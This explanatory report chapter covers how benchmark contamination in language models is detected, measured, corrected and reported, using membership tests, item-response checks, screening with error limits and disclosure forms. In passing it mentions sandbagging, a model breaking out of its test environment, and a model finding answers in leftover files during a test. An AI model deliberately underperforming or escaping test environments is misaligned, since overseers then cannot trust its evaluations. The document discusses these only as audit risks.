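Zawalski and colleagues tested 13 models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, RWKV-4, OLMo and Nemotron families, with 410 million to 56 billion parameters. All had public training data. The researchers compared datasets in that data with benchmarks, news and other material published after each model's training cutoff. Here AUC measures how well each method separated whole datasets, not single texts:

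| Method | AUC across all models |
|---|---|
| CoDeC | 99.9% |
| Zlib | 89.6% |
| Min-K% | 78.5% |
| Average log-probability | 75.7% |

This near-perfect result has the same weakness as the early membership studies, because the seen and unseen datasets differed in age and often in kind. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned four models on one dataset at a time, and the score rose above 90% in every case. Each comparison used the same dataset before and after fine-tuning, so a difference between datasets can't explain the rise.

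CoDeC detects familiarity with a type of data, which is broader than exposure to particular items. Fine-tuning a model on some MMLU questions also produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried CoDeC on four parts of the Pile, a large text collection, it flagged both the training and the held-out portions for all four Pythia models they tested. As a test of whether a model had trained on that exact portion, CoDeC was wrong in 16 of the 32 results, all for held-out portions.

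Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but very varied ones can reach 60% because one item gives little information about the next. The researchers recommend comparing many models on the same dataset and looking for a model whose score stands out. About 100 items give a fairly stable score.

A bank can get a low CoDeC score even if a few of its items have leaked. If clean items would score 15% and leaked ones 95%, a bank in which 5% of the items have leaked would score 19%, which is unremarkable and wouldn't identify any of the leaked items. CoDeC is therefore better at detecting that a developer trained on a whole dataset than at checking a bank for a few leaks.

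### The Poisoned Chalice competition

An auditor with the model's weights can examine its internal activity as well as its probabilities. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that allowed this. Entrants were given Go, Java, Python, Ruby and Rust files and had to distinguish those that a coding model had trained on from those that were neither copies nor near copies of its training data.

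According to the Poisoned Chalice competition's page, the organizers tried to remove easy clues to whether a file was in the training data, including dates later than the training collection, new software libraries and differences in license notices. They trained a program to separate training files from the others by their words alone and kept only the files it misclassified.

Two teams submitted methods. The winner, SERSEM, gave less weight to predictable code and more to comments, long names and other personal touches, and it also examined the model's internal activity. The organizers ran both entries and three standard tests on new files, using StarCoder2-3B and a model that the entrants hadn't received, Mellum:

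| Method | AUC, StarCoder2-3B | AUC, Mellum |
|---|---|---|
| SERSEM | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| The other four methods | 0.563–0.597 | 0.568–0.613 |

SERSEM's small drop on Mellum is encouraging, since many detectors work only on the model their designers used. But the organizers' choice of files may have helped SERSEM. If they kept only files that a word-based program had put in the wrong group, reversing that program's answers would separate those files perfectly. A method that learns from labeled examples could pick up the reversed pattern, but the three standard tests couldn't, because they don't learn from labels. Katzy and colleagues don't report how well a new word-based program separates the final files, which would settle the question.

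An earlier detector based on internal activity also did poorly. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites its AUC as only 0.54 for texts seen once and 0.52 for texts seen twice. Even if SERSEM's result holds up, an auditor who wants to be nearly certain about each flagged file can flag only a small fraction of the files that were in the training data, as Katzy and colleagues point out.

### Screening with a limit on errors

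Sometimes an auditor doesn't need to prove that any item leaked, only to find a set of items that is clean enough to use. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees*, presented a method for this at ACL. It aims to keep the contaminated share of the accepted items below a chosen limit, q, on average. The method, FTD, works like this:

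1. Run several membership tests on every item, and on a reference sample of texts that the model has probably seen.
2. For each test and item, find the share of reference texts that look at least as clean as the item. This is the item's p-value, and a small one suggests that the item is clean.
3. Combine each item's p-values, giving more weight to tests that accept more items.
4. Sort the n combined p-values from smallest to largest. Find the last position j where the p-value is no more than jq/n, and accept every item up to that point.

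Suppose there are ten items and the limit is 10%. The cutoffs for the first four positions are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. If the four smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.025 and 0.048, and the others are above 0.1, the method accepts three items.

Zhang and colleagues tested FTD on three collections of text with three models. Between 8% and 10% of the items it accepted were contaminated, compared with 13% to 29% for single membership tests. FTD kept nearly all the clean items in some cases but only 51% in the worst.

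In another experiment, models were fine-tuned on half of a benchmark's questions to test whether screening with FTD could restore the correct ranking. On GPQA, contaminating Llama 3.1 8B reduced the correlation with the clean ranking to 0.143, and FTD raised it to 0.943. Fine-tuning on the questions probably leaves a much stronger trace than one copy in a web crawl, so an ordinary leak would be harder to screen out.

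The limit holds only if the reference texts resemble the leaked items. One of the three collections uses old Wikipedia articles as its contaminated texts and newer ones as its clean texts, so FTD may have partly sorted articles by age. A poor reference sample could also distort step 3, since a test that wrongly accepts many items gets more weight.

An item can be clean for one model and contaminated for another, which makes it harder to find a single set of items that compares models fairly. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) extends error-controlled screening to several models.

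### When a test finds nothing

A test may find nothing because the items are clean or because it was too weak to detect the leak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for how many items an audit needs:

m ≈ (2.486 / (r × e))²

Here r is the share of items that leaked, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. The constant 2.486 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the leak and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If e is 1 and 20% of the items have leaked, the audit needs about 155 items. If 5% have leaked, it needs about 2,470, more than many benchmarks contain.

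These numbers may still be too low. In nine experiments with small samples, the formula's estimate was only 54% to 86% of the number of items the audit needed. Shihab and colleagues got better results by first simulating the whole audit with items whose contamination status was known. Outsiders rarely have such items for a commercial model, so they often can't tell what a negative result rules out.

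The form of the leak also affects how well a membership test detects it. The researchers trained a small model on four copies of each of 200 reading questions. Exact copies shifted its membership scores by 1.01 on a standardized scale, paraphrases by 0.70 and questions with their words shuffled by 0.44. Training on the answers alone left no detectable trace, so a negative result can't rule out that the answers leaked.

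Contamination tests are also unreliable for reasoning models after further training, according to *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (ICLR 2026).

### Tests that need only answers

Many commercial models return text without probabilities, so an auditor has to rely on the text alone. A completion test gives the model part of an item and asks for the rest. OpenAI used an elaborate version to probe SWE-bench Verified. A simpler version hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Knowledge of the subject is much less help in guessing the exact wording of a wrong option than in finding the right answer.

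In a completion test, an exact match on an unusual detail is strong evidence of exposure and identifies the exposed item, but a match on a stock phrase like "none of the above" is not evidence. Auditors can allow for lucky guesses by running the same test on new questions from the same writers. As Zawalski and colleagues note, completion tests often miss contamination. A model may have learned an answer without being able to recite the question, or its developer may have trained it not to reproduce documents.

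A response-pattern test looks for right and wrong answers that don't fit the model's ability. Under the two-parameter logistic model, a language model with an ability of 0 has about a 5% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5. Given ten such items, it should solve none or one, and its chance of solving four or more is about 1 in 1,200. If it does solve four or more but fails easier questions, a leak of the hard ones is a plausible explanation.

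Other explanations are possible. The model may be unusually good at the topic of those ten items, or their recorded difficulties may be wrong. The statistic that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to catch sandbagging also detects improbable patterns, so a flag alone wouldn't distinguish a leak from deliberate underperformance on the easy items. Writing new items on the same topic and at the same difficulty would help, because a model that is truly good at the topic should do well on those too.

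Finding no unusual pattern is weak evidence that the items are clean, because if leaked items are spread evenly across difficulty levels, the model may just look more capable. In an adaptive test, an unusual pattern is even harder to see unless the auditor adds mismatched questions, as described earlier.

Another approach removes information that a model should need. A model that can answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone may have memorized them, but the options may also give the answer away. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model delete parts of each question, reword it and add irrelevant material. Another copy then answered from the combined versions. Several models scored higher this way than when a single copy passed on the question intact. Song and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that scattered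 clues had triggered memories of the benchmark.

The evidence does not establish that reading. The test used only 100 questions, so a gain of a few points could be due to chance, especially when several numbers of copies are tried. Reworded copies of a question may also contain some of the reasoning needed to answer it, and using several copies gives more chances that one will help. Running the same procedure on newly written questions would show whether the gains depend on prior exposure.

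### Choosing tests for a bank, a seed dataset or a stream

For an item bank, the most useful step is to set aside a random share of the items when the benchmark is created, as *Excess Separability* recommends. Because the reserved items are chosen at random, they should match the others in style, topic and difficulty. An auditor can later test a suspect model on items from both groups and compare the results, using membership tests if probabilities are available and accuracy if not. With 500 items in each group and scores near 50%, the accuracy comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point advantage on the used items. Testing a commercial model on reserved items exposes them to its developer, so the organizers should divide the reserve into batches and use each batch only once per developer.

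Organizers can also plant marker items with arbitrary answers. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) detected every contaminated model in one experiment with six markers and a guaranteed false positive rate of 0.127%, the chance of matching at least four of six randomly chosen answers when each has ten possibilities. Markers can detect contamination when the answer key leaks with the questions, but not when a developer collects only the questions from its servers and writes its own answers, so a bank also needs the reserve. Response-pattern checks take few enough resources to run on every model, but organizers should check a flagged model against the reserve before accusing its developer.

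A seed dataset is usually public, so the organizers should assume that some models have seen it. They can run CoDeC on the original questions for as many models as possible and look for outliers, then use completion tests to find specific items that those models know. For open models, they should search the training data first. These checks don't show whether the leak still helps after the questions have changed. Testing that requires the comparison with a clean model described earlier. Membership tests are a poor choice for the generated questions. Huang, Wang and colleagues found in *Robust Membership Inference for Large Language Models under Adversarial Generative Corruption* that AI-written text can mislead these tests even when a different model wrote it, because it tends to consist of words to which models assign high probability.

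When test items come from a source stream, the main risk is that an older copy of supposedly new material exists. The organizers should search web collections for each new batch before using it and discard items with close matches. They should run that search on their own machines, since typing unpublished questions into an outside search service could leak them. After testing, a date comparison can check the batch as a whole. For open models, error-controlled screening is worth adding if the organizers have texts known to be in the training data that are of the same kind and from about the same period as the new items. If they used older texts from the stream as the reference, the method could accept a leaked item as clean just because it mentions recent events.

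## Deciding what to do with a suspect score

An audit can show that a model has seen a test item without showing that the model benefited. The model may have forgotten the item, or it might have solved it anyway. Song and colleagues write the quantity that matters as

Δ = s_B − s₀

where s_B is the model's score on the benchmark and s₀ is the score it would get if nothing had leaked.

### What repeated copies do to a score

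The most direct way to measure Δ is to train otherwise identical models with and without the test in their training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, using small models of 34 million to 344 million parameters. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems, into the models' web training text. The models had to write out solutions instead of choosing from options.

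With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as clean ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum. But a single copy already made the reference solutions easier to predict, and in almost every case easier than the researchers' fitted trend implies for a clean model with unlimited training. That comparison relies on a long extrapolation, but it shows how an auditor can correctly identify a leak and still be wrong to distrust the score, because a membership test might detect the one copy in a model that still can't solve the problems.

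Reciting a solution takes a long run of correct tokens, which helps explain why so many copies were needed. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorized solution a probability of 99%. It will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 1,000-token solution about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per token, the chances rise to 90% and 37%.

This also makes memorized answers sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by about half in models with ten copies or fewer, and by up to a factor of 40 in heavily contaminated ones. The figure of one half is rough because those scores were already close to zero. An auditor could run a suspect test at both settings, but would need an uncontaminated model of similar ability to know how large a drop to expect.

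The advantage disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers. But in Singh's experiment, nearly all of the gain remained after rewording, probably because the models had to recall only one short value. The MATH models were also far too small to do competition mathematics. A large model might remember the key step of a solution and work out the rest, and the MATH experiment can't measure how much that would help.

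Later training can change the effect again. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made the test solutions more predictable for models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set, but less predictable for models trained on more, because those models were forgetting what they had memorized. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning helped in 14 of 17 cases. A model's test score can therefore fall while its skill grows, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a new version with a lower score is worse.

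### The contamination paradox

Some experiments find that leaks raise scores sharply, and others find almost no effect. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) tested models whose training data had benchmark questions scattered through it at random. With about 20 training tokens per parameter, the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget, a single exposure raised accuracy on the leaked questions by as much as three points. The effect nearly vanished when the models were trained on far more data, as leading developers' models are.

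*The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the model's size, which limits how much it can memorize, and to how much memorizing the test reduces the model's overall training error. That reduction depends on the test's share of the training data, which the paper calls the dose.

The same number of leaked copies can make up very different shares of a model's training data. One copy of the MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens. The 344-million-parameter model trained on roughly 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its data. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0009%. Training on new text also diluted the leak in the MATH experiments, where even the advantage the 93-million-parameter model gained from a single copy shrank as training continued.

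This doesn't make leaks harmless in large commercial models. At any given number of copies, the larger MATH models gained more from contamination than the smaller ones. Timing also matters, because little fresh text follows a test that enters the data late. A test also makes up a much larger share of a small fine-tuning set than of a web crawl. Direct training on test items, as in the *BeyondBench* experiment, can bring a score close to 100%. An auditor who knows only that a test file was somewhere in the training data can't predict its effect. The developer could help by disclosing how many copies the model saw and at what stage of training.

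### Does contamination change the ranking?

Contamination could inflate scores without reordering a leaderboard. If every model gained about four points, a buyer could still pick the best one. Even uneven gains of a few points won't move a very weak model above a very strong one.

Contamination doesn't raise every model's score equally, though. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that inflation depends on a model's size, which can change the ranking. Training cutoffs also differ, so a newer model may have seen items that an older one could not have.

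The forecasting study *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* seems to show that results change substantially when only clean questions are counted. The rank correlation between 15 models' results on all 208 questions and on the 94 clean ones was only 0.532. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth, and GPT-5.4 Mini fell from sixth to 13th. The large commercial models' lead over small local ones also shrank. The error of the local models' averaged forecasts was 35.8% higher than that of the commercial models' on the full set, but only 8.9% higher on the clean one.

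The smaller lead is better evidence than the individual ranks. The lead also shrank, to 13.4%, on the 48 clean questions from the original 208, so the 46 added questions don't explain the drop. The ranks are very noisy because with only 15 models, a 95% interval around a correlation of 0.532 runs from about 0.03 to 0.82. The models were also poor at the clean questions. Their average forecast had an error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering "50%", so differences among them may have little to do with skill. Drawing many random sets of 94 questions from the full collection would show how much reordering to expect from chance.

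*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), a study of models that fact-check claims involving text and images, found that Gemini 3.0 Flash led on contaminated claims with 61.2%, while GPT-5.2 led on uncontaminated ones with 52.8%. These scores give each possible verdict equal weight. The most contaminated model also had the largest fall in accuracy, and Qwen3.5-122B lost 10.9 points. But the two sets contain different claims, so part of the change could come from differences in difficulty or subject.

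Both sides of this dispute can be right, because a correlation for the whole leaderboard is barely affected by a change in first place. If the top two models on a list of 20 swap places and nothing else changes, the rank correlation with the old list is still above 0.998. A small leak can cause that swap. If two models each have a true score of 70% and one has memorized 10% of the items, that model gains three points, which is often more than the gap between leading models. A buyer can usually trust a 20-point lead on a contaminated test, but should check a three-point lead on clean items.

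### Estimating the excess

An auditor who can sort the items into suspect and clean ones can estimate Δ with a reference model known to be clean. Here is an illustrative calculation with invented scores:

| Model | 80 suspect items | 120 clean items | All 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 90% | 55% | 69% |
| Clean reference | 80% | 55% | 65% |

The suspect model does 35 points better on the suspect items than on the clean ones. The reference does 25 points better, so the suspect items are probably easier. The excess is

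(90 − 55) − (80 − 55) = 10 points

Since 80 of the 200 items are suspect, this adds 10 × 80/200 = 4 points to the total score. Without the leak, the suspect model would score about 65%, the same as the reference.

That estimate is very uncertain. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of the excess is

√(0.9 × 0.1/80 + 0.8 × 0.2/80 + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45/120) = 0.085

or about 8.5 points. The 95% interval runs from −7 to 27 points, which is −3 to 11 points on the total. The audit can't exclude zero, but it can't exclude a serious leak either. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an excess only if the excess were about 21 points, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm. Detecting ten points that reliably would take about 900 items in the same proportions.

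Because both models took the same test, comparing their answers item by item can reduce the standard error. Suppose that on the suspect items, the suspect model alone solved 12 and the reference alone solved 4, while on the clean items each solved 12 that the other missed. The standard error would then fall to 6.4 points, but the interval would still include zero. Auditors should keep the individual answers as well as the totals, since this comparison requires them.

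If the auditor flags items because the model did surprisingly well on them, the excess will be positive even without a leak. Searching the training data for copies of the items avoids this circularity because it doesn't depend on the model's answers.

The estimate can also be too low if training on leaked items improved scores on the clean ones. According to *soft contamination*, a summary of the study by Spiesberger and colleagues, fine-tuning on near copies at realistic rates raised scores by 18 to 22 points on the copied items and by 13 to 19 on other items from the same benchmark. Comparing suspect and clean items would miss most of the inflation in such a case.

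In the invented example, the evidence is too weak to justify subtracting four points from the score. But the model shouldn't be advertised as better than the reference, because its whole lead comes from suspect items.

### Removing items, recalibrating and replacing the source

Organizers should check their scoring program before attributing a suspect score to a leak. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found that EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used scoring program, gave MATH's own reference solutions only about 70%. They worked with the developers to fix the problem in August 2025. Scoring the reference solutions takes minutes and could reveal an error that affects scores more than most leaks do.

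If only some items are suspect, removing them is usually the best first step. In the example, this would reduce both models' scores to 55%. The suspect items were easier, so the drop doesn't mean that either model was overrated by that much. The new scores can be compared with each other but not with old scores on all 200 items. They are also less precise: the suspect model's standard error rises from 3.3 points to 4.5.

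An adaptive test handles removal better because its ability scale accounts for item difficulty. The organizers can drop the leaked answers and recompute the estimate from the rest. However, the program chose the remaining items to match an inflated estimate, so they may be too hard. In the earlier worst case with a 40% leak, 16 of the 40 items have leaked and the other 24 are about one unit too hard. Removing the 16 raises the standard error from 0.21 to 0.36. Adding about 27 well-matched clean items would restore the original precision.

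The organizers need to recalibrate when the calibration models have seen leaked items and this has distorted the item bank. They don't need to recalibrate because one model has memorized an item, since the item's difficulty for other models hasn't changed. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that exposure lowers an item's discrimination, but exposure can also raise it, as the earlier example of memorization among stronger models showed. The organizers should recalibrate on models that haven't seen the items. If none of those models are strong enough, they have to remove the item.

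Replacing the source of the questions makes sense when new items keep leaking for the same reason. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test whose questions come from published case reports. Keeping the questions secret doesn't help, because the reports are already on the web. The organizers could use unpublished cases or write questions that require evidence from several reports. Either change would improve later tests but wouldn't correct scores already published.

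Organizers should withdraw results when too few clean items remain to support the claim people are making, or when the answer key is also unreliable. OpenAI had both problems with SWE-bench Verified. Organizers don't always have to withdraw the whole benchmark. They can withdraw one model's score if only that model is contaminated, or withdraw a ranking but keep broad performance groups. They should leave the old results available with a warning so that others can reanalyze them.

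### Correcting a score

Correction means keeping the old items and estimating what the model would have scored without the leak. The simplest version is to subtract the excess. Wei (2026) proposes preparing for correction by inserting some test examples into the training data at known rates. A developer could then measure how much exposure raises a score. Outsiders couldn't do this for a finished model, and the inserted examples would poorly predict the effect of other kinds of leaks, such as translations or worked solutions.

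Other methods change how the model writes its answers, to keep it from reciting. Researchers have usually judged these methods by whether the repaired model's average score matches that of a clean model. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao et al., August 2026) showed why this can mislead. Suppose a clean model solves question A 80% of the time and question B 20%, while a repaired model solves A 20% of the time and B 80%. Both average 50%, but the repaired model's solve rate is off by 60 points on each question.

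Their alternative measure, SA-PPG, works like this:

1. Ask the clean model and the repaired model each question 50 times, and record the share of correct answers.
2. For each question, take the difference between the two shares, ignoring its sign.
3. Group the questions by how often the clean model solves them, for example 0–2%, 2–4% and so on.
4. Average the differences within each group, then average the groups.

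Grouping the questions prevents a useless repair method from scoring well. The clean Llama 2 model always failed nearly a quarter of the questions in GSM8K, so a "repair" that made the model fail everything would match the clean model exactly on those questions. This method beat two of the four real repair methods under a plain average over questions, but came last when the questions were grouped.

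To test the methods, Hou and colleagues trained a copy of the clean model on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. These are the results for Llama 2, where 0 would be a perfect repair:

| Method | Difference in average score | SA-PPG |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.319 | 0.326 |
| TED | 0.281 | 0.325 |
| Shortcut neuron patching | 0.181 | 0.248 |
| LNE-blocking | 0.024 | 0.293 |
| RailCap | 0.073 | 0.191 |

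LNE-blocking estimates how contaminated each question is and pushes the model away from its memorized answer accordingly. It restored the average almost perfectly but barely improved the results for individual questions. It left some questions too easy for the model and made others too hard, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average.

RailCap, Hou and colleagues' own method, first records the answer the model considers most likely. Whenever a new answer repeats four tokens in a row from the recorded one, RailCap lowers the probability of the next memorized token to that of the second most likely token, which gives the model a chance to depart from the memorized answer. RailCap had the lowest SA-PPG in all six settings the researchers tested, which combined three models with original or paraphrased leaks.

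Even so, RailCap's errors are large. An SA-PPG of 0.191 means an average miss of 19 percentage points per question after grouping. Noise explains some of that but not most of it, since two batches of 50 answers from the same clean model differed by about four points per question. RailCap also requires control over the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't offer. Calculating SA-PPG requires a clean copy of the suspect model, so researchers can use it to choose a correction method in experiments but not to certify a real model's corrected score.

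A corrected score is best published next to the original, with its uncertainty. It shouldn't replace a score on clean items when there are enough of them. It is an especially poor basis for adaptive testing, where errors on individual items affect which items come next.

### What to publish with the score

Readers can't make any of these judgments from a model's name and a percentage alone. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

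Angulo and colleagues have designed a form with four fields to accompany each score: results for subgroups of items, the conditions of the test, controls against contamination, and whether outsiders can generate new items. The third field covers five routes by which an answer can reach a model. The model may have trained on the item, the document behind it, the later outcome of an event in the question, or many items with the same pattern. It may also find the answer during the test, for example on the web or in a file left on the test computer. Keeping the items private blocks only the first route. The last route depends on the run, so a benchmark's designers can't rule it out in advance.

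An answer on the form can be "unknown" if nobody outside the company can check, nobody has checked, or the information is confidential, and the reason must be given. This is sensible, because requiring certainty would encourage guesses. The form also has rules against overconfidence. One of the researchers' sample records marks the last route as controlled because the model had no network access and people reviewed its transcripts. Under the form's rules, that entry changes to "unknown" because nobody monitored whether the model had broken out of its test environment.

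Current practice falls well short of this. Two outside reviewers examined the first capability score in each of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 13% of the documents fully described the test conditions, 5% fully addressed training on the items themselves, and none covered all five routes. The reviewers often disagreed about how to apply the categories, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but their disagreement can't explain a gap this wide.

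Adaptive scores need a few more entries, because each model gets different items from a bank with its own history. Here is a sample record for the imaginary science test described earlier, with invented results:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source dates | 18 items from papers posted in March 2026, with the earliest known draft from October 2025; 22 items generated from an exam published in 2019 |
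| Training cutoff | June 2026, the last data collection date according to the developer |
| Calibration | April 2026, on 100 models; seven had probably seen the old exam |
| Items shown | 40 in the test and 1,000 in the audit; the organizers keep the list and will publish it when they retire the items |
| Exposure | The developer's earlier models had received 6 of the 40; the most-used item had gone to 35% of models of similar ability |
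| Test conditions | One attempt per item, no web access, transcripts reviewed, no separate monitoring of the test environment |
| Audits | A web search found copies of 3 of the 40 items; accuracy was 3 points higher on 500 used items than on 500 reserved ones |
| Power of the audits | About an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between used and reserved items; unknown for the web search |
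| Score | Ability 0.84, standard error 0.21; without the 3 copied items, 0.79, standard error 0.22 |
| Unknown | Whether the developer trained on items from earlier tests |

The power entry keeps readers from taking "no significant difference" to mean "no leak". In this record, the test could easily have missed a five-point advantage on used items. The source dates also matter, because the March papers came out before the model's June cutoff, so none of the 40 items was certain to be new to the model.

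Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that their form can't prevent false entries. But the organizers can fill in almost all of a record like this one from their own files. They depend on the developer only for the training cutoff and for what happened to the items after earlier tests.
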